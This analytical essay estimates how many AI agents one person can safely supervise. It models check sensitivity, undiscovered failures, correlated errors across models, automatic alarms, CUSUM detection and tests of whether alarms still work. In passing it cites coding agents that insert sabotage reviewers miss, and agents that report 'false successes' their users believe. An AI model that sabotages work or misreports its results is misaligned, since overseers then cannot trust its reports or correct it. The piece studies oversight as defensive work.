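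In practice, one person can sometimes manage a team larger than fan-out. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found that the largest manageable team was always at least as large as fan-out, because interaction and neglect times vary and good scheduling helps. Some of this probably applies to agents too. A supervisor who knows that an agent has failed can pause it and repair it later with little harm. Postponing a check is riskier, because an agent whose failure has gone unnoticed keeps running in the meantime.

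### What happens with too many agents

In practice, a manager may fix the number of agents first. The supervisor then checks them in turn, so the interval between checks grows with the number of agents. Suppose q = 0.5 and the supervisor does nothing but check. With 10 agents, the supervisor checks each one every 50 minutes, the mean latency is 75 minutes, and on average about 0.6 agents have an undiscovered failure at any moment. With 20 agents, the interval and the latency both double, and the average rises to 2.2. The number of undiscovered failures therefore grows almost with the square of the number of agents.

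Repairs make the growth steeper because they take time away from checks. The next table includes repair time, assumes the supervisor is always busy, and leaves out the agents under repair.

| Agents | Each agent checked every | Working correctly | In undiscovered failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 min | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 65 min | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2 h 50 min | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| 41 | 8 h 53 min | 24.6 | 16.4 |

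Going from 10 agents to 20 adds about seven that work correctly and three that don't. Going from 20 to 41, the number the original formula gives, adds eight that work correctly and 13 that don't.

The supervisor is equally busy in every row, so workload is not a warning sign. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem oversight saturation and warns that it can exist unnoticed long before anyone discovers a specific failure. It also expects reviewers under this pressure to trust the agents too much and start approving work by reflex. The table doesn't account for this effect because it holds q at 0.5.

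The number of agents that produces the most net output depends on how much harm an undetected failure does. In this example, the best number is about 24 if an hour of undetected failure cancels out one hour of correct work, ten if it cancels out five hours, and three if it cancels out 20.

### Which input matters most

Writing p for the limit on the share of time in undiscovered failure, and k for 1/q − 1/2, the formula for N becomes

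N = M / ((1 − p)(ck/p + R))

Here ck/p is the time the supervisor spends on checks per failure (150 minutes in the example). The table shows the effect of improving one input by a factor of two while the others stay the same.

| Change | Agents |
|---|---|
| None (q = 0.5) | 7.0 |
| Sensitivity rises from 0.5 to 1 | 15.8 |
| Mean time to failure rises from 20 to 40 hours | 14.0 |
| Limit rises from 5% to 10% | 12.7 |
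| Check takes 2.5 minutes instead of 5 | 12.0 |
| Repair takes 15 minutes instead of 30 | 7.7 |

Improving the sensitivity of checks, q, helps most when it is low. Raising q from 0.8 to 1 only increases the number of agents one person can supervise from 12 to about 16. Faster repairs hardly help, although repair time is the only burden of supervision in the original formula.

Better checks often take longer. Because c and k appear only as a product, a perfect check that takes 15 minutes allows as many agents as a five-minute check with q = 0.5. The perfect check allows more agents if it takes less than three times as long as the other.

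Doubling the mean time to failure doubles the number of agents one person can supervise, provided that the estimate is right and checks stay as good as before. But systems with similar average reliability can need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

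The tolerated loss is a choice, and a stricter limit reduces the number of agents one person can supervise. With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, one person could supervise four agents if checks were perfect, one agent if q = 0.5, and not even one if q = 0.25.

Measured values for sensitivity give low numbers of agents per person. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects and spent just under eight minutes per task on average. With these figures for q and c and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives three agents, or two with the 70% ceiling. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since participants spent part of the eight minutes on repairs. *ParallelPilot* cites a study of more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. If q were 0.06, one person couldn't supervise even one agent within the 5% limit. Deliberate sabotage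 is presumably harder to find than an ordinary mistake, so this is closer to a worst case.

Some work also takes much longer than five or eight minutes to check. In Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), the Stanford professor Andrew Hall describes asking a coding agent to update one of his old papers. He then hired a graduate student to audit the result by hand, a check too slow to repeat every 42 minutes. The student found that the agent had failed to collect some of the data and had coded some of it incorrectly.

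### Failures that agents share

So far, we have assumed that agents fail independently, but agents that run on the same model, or use the same tools and instructions, may fail together.

Correlation between failures doesn't change the average number of agents in undiscovered failure. If seven agents each spend 5% of their time in that state, an average of 0.35 are in it at any moment. If the failures are independent, all seven will almost never be in it at once, but if the agents always fail together, all seven will be in it 5% of the time. Whether that is worse depends on how the damage from simultaneous failures adds up.

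Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, work out how shared errors affect AI systems that act on guesses about their teammates. Suppose two guesses are each wrong 20% of the time. If a task needs both to be right, errors that always coincide lower the failure rate to 20%, from 36% when errors are independent. If one right guess is enough, they raise it from 4% to 20%. The second case is probably more important for someone supervising agents, because it includes any arrangement in which one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

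Better models may not remove the problem. In the same study, three copies of a model each judged a teammate from what they had observed. The individual error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. The tasks were games and task assignments, so the effect could differ considerably in size in software work.

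As with the AI judges discussed earlier, using several providers doesn't make failures independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a pool were wrong at the same time on about 3% of questions. This was far more than expected from the average correlation between pairs of models, and the gap remained when the pool had only one model per provider.

#### One discovery can expose the rest

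Shared failures can be detected sooner because the supervisor needs to find only one of them. Suppose the seven agents in the example all develop the same fault at the same moment. The supervisor checks each agent every 42 minutes, so she checks one of the seven every six minutes. With q = 0.5, she finds the first failure after an average of nine minutes instead of 63. She can then look for the same fault in the other six, and one repair might fix them all.

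This assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice the fault. But a fault that looks like success in the first agent will probably look like success in the other six, so the supervisor may check all seven several times a day without noticing it.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug introduced by a change to its coding agent on 26 March 2026. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the agent kept discarding its earlier reasoning from then on, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug therefore affected the sessions that users had left alone the longest. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and internal use.

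Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Two other changes in the same period had also made the agent worse, for different groups of users at different times, so the overall decline looked inconsistent. At first, the company found the complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. On 10 April, 15 days after the change, it released a single fix for the bug. Many people had noticed a problem, but most of them could not have fixed the cause. A developer with five affected sessions would also have had no healthy session to compare them with.

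### When the other assumptions fail

The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the failure. With the earlier mixture of easy and hard failures, average sensitivity is still 0.5, but staying within the 5% limit requires a check every 12 minutes, which reduces the number of agents from seven to two. If checks cannot find some failures and nothing else reveals them, one person cannot safely supervise even one agent by this measure.

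Sensitivity can also fall as the number of checks rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and finds that sending more of an agent's actions to the reviewer can make the outcome less safe. This result comes from a model rather than an experiment with people, but the conditions in the example would be tiring. With seven agents, the supervisor checks one every six minutes, and on average only one check in 15 is of an agent that has failed. If tiredness lowered q from 0.5 to 0.4, the supervisor could oversee five agents instead of seven.

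Agents also differ in how much harm they can do, so checking them all equally often wastes time. For a fixed amount of checking, expected damage is lowest when each agent is checked at a frequency proportional to the square root of the damage it does per hour of failure (as long as L is short compared with M). Suppose one of four agents handles payments and does 16 times as much damage per hour of failure as each of the others. Checking it four times as often as each of the others makes expected damage 36% lower than checking all four equally.

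One person can supervise more agents when failures surface without a check. If undiscovered failures surface after eight hours on average, because a test fails or a customer complains, the number of agents rises only from 7.0 to 7.8. If they surface after two hours, it rises to 12. If they surface after an hour, the 5% limit holds without any checks, and one person could supervise about 42 agents. The original formula gives almost the same answer because it was designed for failures that surface without a check.

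Finally, the calculation assumes that the agents run only while someone is supervising them. An agent with M = 20 hours that runs alone for 16 hours overnight has a 55% chance of failing before morning.

### Is there a safe number?

The result ranges from less than one agent to 42, so no single number of agents per person is safe for every deployment. If a company announces a limit of ten agents per employee, nobody can tell whether that limit is safe unless the company also states what the agents do, how good the checks are and how much failure it accepts.

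A number of agents per person is still usable if it is tied to a stated loss limit, mainly because a manager can work backwards from it. Suppose each person must supervise 20 agents within the 5% limit and be busy no more than 70% of the time. If M is 20 hours and a repair takes 30 minutes, checks must be perfect and take less than a minute and a half. If checks still take five minutes with q = 0.5, the agents must run for an average of 81 hours before failing. A manager who can't show that either condition is met is in effect accepting a loss of more than 5%.

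The inputs will be uncertain, especially M and q. N is proportional to M, so if the estimate of M could be off by a factor of two, so could the number of agents. It seems sensible to start at the low end of the range and add agents only when audits of randomly chosen work support it.

### How many agents people run

Most people who use agents seem to run one or a few at a time. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 69% said they used a single agent in their current work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's data on its coding agent, Codex, and found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

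OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile. Axios reports that more than 60% of Codex users run more than one task at once at some point during the day. But according to a summary of the OpenAI paper by Vaughan (2026), about 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations ran no agents concurrently in a week in June. The two sources may count different users or define concurrent use differently. The Next Web points out that nobody outside OpenAI has verified the paper's usage figures, and that the paper has no data on whether output quality improved.

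Heavier users run more agents at once. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that only 10.7% of OpenAI staff run one workflow at a time, while 28.6% regularly oversee five or more agents. The developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* typically ran two to four sessions. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who described handing small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions.

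These numbers are close to the two to seven agents in the calculation for imperfect checks, but probably by coincidence. The developers were mostly limited by demands they could see. One who ran five or six sessions said he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". An agent that asks a question every few minutes has a short neglect time, so the original formula would already give a small number of agents. If agents become better at working without asking, that limit will disappear, but the limit from silent failures will remain. The number of sessions running at once also leaves out finished work, which can contain undiscovered failures long after the session has ended.

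The largest reported numbers of agents per person involve a different kind of supervision, in which agents oversee other agents. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, ran five sessions in his terminal and relied on notifications to know when one needed him. In June, he told a conference that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning and that on some days it was thousands or tens of thousands, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code...*. Checking 10,000 agents once each in an eight-hour day would leave less than three seconds per agent. Cherny explained that other agents now do the prompting, so he can't be supervising each one in the sense used here. Some of the developers studied by Park and colleagues also hand part of the supervision to other agents. The number of failures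 that go undiscovered then depends mainly on what those agents detect and report.

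## Do automatic alarms allow more agents per person?

An automatic alarm lets one person supervise more agents if it saves more checking time than its false alarms use up. The alarm could be a simple program, a statistical classifier or another agent that examines finished work and flags tasks that look wrong for the supervisor. Good and bad work often look alike, so someone has to choose how suspicious a task must look before the alarm fires. A lower threshold catches more failures and catches them sooner, but it also makes the supervisor check more sound work.

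A few alarms largely avoid this trade-off. For example, a program that looks up every promised refund in the payments database will rarely be wrong about whether the refund exists. But much of what agents produce, such as research reports, cannot be checked against a record. Numbers below without a named source are invented.

### What false alarms do to the workload

Suppose 20 agents complete 400 tasks in a day, of which 20 are false successes. An alarm catches 75% of the false successes and wrongly flags 25% of the correct tasks, which is roughly the accuracy of Advani's classifiers on customer-service tasks. It flags 110 tasks, of which 15 are false successes and 95 are correct, and misses five false successes. At five minutes a check, the supervisor spends 550 minutes on the flagged tasks, compared with 2,000 minutes for checking every task.

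Only 14% of the flags are real, but the supervisor finds 15 false successes by checking the 110 flagged tasks. She would find five or six if she checked 110 tasks at random.

To work out from this how many agents she can supervise, suppose she can be busy for 70% of an eight-hour day, each repair takes 30 minutes, and she recognises every failure she checks.

| What the supervisor checks | Checks per 400 tasks | False successes missed | Agents per person |
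|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Tasks flagged by the alarm | 110 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Flagged tasks and a random fifth of the rest | 168 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Flagged tasks, if the alarm wrongly flags 5% instead of 25% | 34 | 5 | 10.8 |
| Flagged tasks, if the alarm catches 95% instead of 75% | 114 | 1 | 5.9 |

The alarm cuts checking time by almost three quarters, but the number of agents one person can supervise rises only from 2.6 to 6.7 because the supervisor still has to make the repairs. Reducing false alarms would raise that number further. Catching more failures lowers it slightly, since the supervisor has more to repair, but leaves far fewer failures undiscovered. A company that judges an alarm only by how many agents it allows would therefore choose the wrong improvement if missed failures are expensive.

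More reliable agents would save little checking time. If only four of the 400 tasks were false successes, the alarm would still flag 102 tasks, 99 of which the agents had done correctly. The number of checks would fall by only 7%, even though false successes had fallen by 80%.

The table assumes that the supervisor's checks are perfect. If she recognises only half of the failures she looks at, she misses ten on average when she checks everything and 12.5 when she checks only the flagged tasks. The alarm then adds 2.5 missed failures, compared with five if her checks are perfect. She could also use the time the alarm saves to check more carefully. If a perfect check takes 15 minutes, she can check all 110 flagged tasks in 1,650 minutes and miss only five failures. This takes less time than quick checks of everything and misses half as many failures, but it leaves little time to supervise more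 agents.

### The failures that the alarm clears

The alarm leaves 290 tasks unflagged, and five of them (1.7%) are false successes. The chance of a false success is 5% for a task not screened by an alarm, so the supervisor can reasonably trust an unflagged task more. But she and her colleagues may treat the lack of a flag as approval, and then nobody will check those five.

Without the alarm, she might have checked 110 tasks at random, with a 27.5% chance of catching each false success. With the alarm, she finds more failures in total, but she won't discover the five it misses until something else reveals them. Those five are probably also the most convincing. If such failures take 60 days to surface and the alarm misses five every day, about 300 will be undiscovered at any time.

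Checking only flagged tasks also hides any failures the alarm misses, so the alarm will seem to catch everything. Checking the random fifth in the table takes another 290 minutes per 400 tasks and finds only one more false success on average. Its main benefit is that, after a few weeks, the company can estimate how many failures the alarm misses.

### False alarm demand

In *False Alarm Demand*, Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues (2009) add a term for false alarms to the neglect tolerance model, arguing that the original ignores erroneous interactions between operator and robot. They call these interactions false alarms, although no detector is involved. The robot rejects a correct instruction in a false positive and accepts an incorrect one in a false negative.

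False alarm time (FAT) is the time it takes to identify such an error and bring the robot back to its earlier performance. False alarm demand (FAD) is its share of the total time spent on interaction and errors, and robot attention demand (RAD) now includes it:

FAD = FAT / (IT + FAT)

RAD = (IT + FAT) / (IT + NT + FAT)

Fan-out is still the inverse of RAD:

FO = NT / (IT + FAT) + 1

The earlier robot had six minutes of neglect time and two of interaction time. If it loses another minute per cycle to errors, false alarm demand is 1/3 and fan-out falls from 4 to 3. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Elara, Calderon and colleagues (2010) report that predicted fan-out dropped significantly in all their experimental cases once they included false alarms.

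#### The soccer experiments

Elara's group tested the model in a study published in the proceedings of NIST's *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) Workshop* (2009). Twenty people guided real and simulated humanoid robots, about half a metre tall, to a ball on a soccer field, either by steering continuously or by setting waypoints. They guided a second robot while neglecting the first. The path to the ball had five obstacles in half of the 80 ten-minute sessions and 15 in the other half.

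| | Five obstacles | 15 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 40 | 40 |
| Correct instructions rejected | 46 | 68 |
| Incorrect instructions accepted | 22 | 35 |
| Total false alarms | 68 | 103 |

False alarms rose from 1.7 to 2.6 per session. Rejected instructions came mainly from faults in the interface, software and hardware, while accepted mistakes came mainly from operators who misunderstood the controls or the task. Performance was 7% to 13% lower with 15 obstacles, depending on the type of robot and control.

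False alarm demand was higher with waypoints than with continuous steering. An operator who is steering sees an error at once, but an error during neglect goes unnoticed until the next visit. FAT therefore includes both the operator's work and the detection latency (L), which is the time before anyone knows about the error. The extended formula counts an unnoticed error as work for the operator, a weakness it shares with Cummings and Mitchell's formula.

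The researchers judged the results "largely consistent" with their model, mostly by comparing the shapes of performance curves. In *Extended neglect tolerance model & human robot teams*, Elara, Calderon and Zhou (2011) later tested a walking-assistance robot, raising the threshold from 50% to 80% of peak performance. They found that the extended model estimated performance and attention demand better than the original. One research group ran all these tests.

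The formula works better for a detector's false alarms, because they do take up the supervisor's time. In the example with 400 tasks, each agent takes 50 minutes of her day. She spends almost 24 of those minutes checking tasks that were done correctly, so false alarm demand is 48%.

### Operators who receive real alarms

Even an alarm that reports only real failures can leave a long delay. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had 30 people search a simulated building for victims with six robots. When a robot got into trouble, the operator had to notice and steer it free. Each person did one 15-minute session without alarms, one with an alarm for every robot in trouble, and one that showed only the oldest alarm.

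Without alarms, failed robots waited a total of 1,210 seconds before the operator selected them. The total was 1,120 seconds with one alarm shown at a time and 933 with all alarms visible. Only the difference between 1,210 and 933 was statistically significant. If these are totals per session, an average of 1.3 robots were waiting at any moment without alarms and 1.0 with all alarms visible. Operators were presumably busy with other work for much of the time that robots still waited, and a better alarm would not change that.

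Operators with all alarms visible also reached victims sooner, but they did not find more victims, cover more ground or report a lower workload. The experiment always used six robots, so it can't show whether alarms would let an operator handle more.

In another experiment, with eight robots, Lewis and colleagues compared three ways of presenting alarms. Operators who saw all the alarms fixed an average of 17.8 failures but overlooked 15 victims that had appeared on camera. Those who saw only the oldest alarm fixed 15.7 failures and overlooked 11 victims. The alarms did not cover victims, so if alarms drew the attention of a supervisor of AI agents in a similar way, the supervisor could be slower to notice failures that set off no alarm. But the experiment had no session without alarms, and in the earlier experiment alarms seemed to free up attention for victims.

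### How long an alarm should wait for evidence

So far the alarm has judged each task separately. If an agent starts to fail and keeps failing, an alarm can combine weak evidence from several tasks. Statisticians call this quickest change detection, which aims to detect a change in a data stream as soon as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate.

A standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum). Suppose 10% of customers write again within an hour when an airline agent is working correctly, and 45% do when it is failing. Compared with a customer of a working agent, a customer of a failing one is 4.5 times as likely to write again and 0.61 times as likely not to. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 1.5 and −0.5, so doubling them gives scores of about +3 for a second message and −1 for none. The alarm adds up these scores, resets the total to zero if it would go negative,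 and fires when the total reaches a threshold, which is 7 in this example.

In this series, the agent starts to fail at conversation 9:

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer wrote again | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

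The second message at conversation 3 is a coincidence, and the total returns to zero. After the change, second messages come often enough that the total keeps building, and the alarm fires at conversation 13, the fifth under failure. Without the resets to zero, a long period of good work would build up a large negative total, which would have to be made up before the alarm could fire. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes CUSUM as starting its sum at the most likely point of change.

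The choice of threshold sets the balance between delay and false alarms. These averages follow from the rates in the example, starting from a total of zero:

| Threshold | Conversations between false alarms | Conversations until a failing agent sets off the alarm | False alarms a day from 20 working agents (400 conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 211 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 949 | 11.6 | 0.4 |

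Raising the threshold by three points makes false alarms 4.5 times rarer but delays detection by only three or four conversations per agent. A supervisor with 4.5 times as many agents could therefore raise the threshold and get the same number of false alarms a day as before.

This works only if failure changes the data. If customers of a failing agent believe its false reports and don't write again, the total will stay near zero indefinitely. An agent that has used a poor strategy from the start shows no change either, and a single false success among many correct tasks is too brief for CUSUM to detect. The calculation also uses a known rate of second messages after the change, but the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that the distribution after a change is usually not known exactly.

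### Watching only some of the agents

A supervisor can get some evidence only by reading the agent's work herself, and she can't read everything. Statisticians have studied this problem for sensors and other data sources. *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020) covers the case where an observer can see only a fixed number of many independent data streams at each step. A change affects a few streams, but the observer doesn't know which, so he has to decide where to look next as well as when to raise the alarm.

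The simplest policy is to check the streams in turn. *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data* (2024) studies a version of this policy with a limit on false alarms. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* allows the observer to watch only one stream at a time, which is closest to a single supervisor's position. It describes a conflict between searching for the stream that has changed and staying with the most suspicious one to confirm the change quickly.

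Suppose the supervisor in the earlier example has 20 agents and reads one conversation at a time. A conversation looks suspicious to her 10% of the time if the agent is working and 45% if it is failing, and she keeps a CUSUM total for each agent with an alarm threshold of 7. If she reads one conversation from each agent in turn, she will read about 150 conversations between the start of a failure and the alarm. If she stays with an agent for as long as its total is above zero, she will read about 70. Both policies produce one false alarm per 211 conversations read, so staying with suspicious agents cuts the delay by about half without causing more false alarms.

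But reading even 70 conversations takes almost six hours at five minutes each. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* confirms that, in general, observing a smaller share of the data means a longer delay. An automatic alarm that reads every conversation avoids this limit, even if it judges each one less accurately than a person would.

### When the alarm stops working

A broken alarm is a silent failure, like the empty checks in Wu's system, because an alarm that doesn't fire looks the same whether the agents are working or the alarm is broken.

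Frequent false alarms make it easier to notice when an alarm has stopped working. The supervisor who expects about 110 flags a day will notice a day without any. With a threshold of 10, the CUSUM alarm for 20 healthy agents would fire only every two or three days, and there is a 5% chance that it would stay quiet for a whole week even if it were working. For a single agent, it would fire about every seven weeks, so the supervisor could infer almost nothing from a month of silence.

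The supervisor can check that an alarm still works by setting it off on purpose, as Wu did. If an alarm breaks after 100 days on average and she tests it once a week, it will be broken without her knowledge about 3.4% of the time. With a daily test, that falls to 0.5%. The test should cover the whole path, from a planted false success in a test account to a message that reaches her. If she tests only the program that detects failures, she will miss delivery faults, such as messages going to a former employee's inbox.

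One planted failure that any working alarm would catch can show that the alarm still fires, but not whether it still catches 75% of realistic failures. That share could fall without any fault in the alarm, for example if a new model produces reports with different wording. To check for a drop, the supervisor could plant 20 realistic failures and investigate if the alarm catches fewer than 12. She would investigate needlessly about 4% of the time if the alarm still caught 75%, and would notice a drop to 40% about 94% of the time.

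Each agent needs its own test, since an alarm that works for 19 agents may never have been connected to the twentieth. Someone also has to notice when a test alarm fails to arrive. Scheduling tests at a fixed time helps, because a supervisor who expects a test message at nine every morning will probably notice by ten if it hasn't come.
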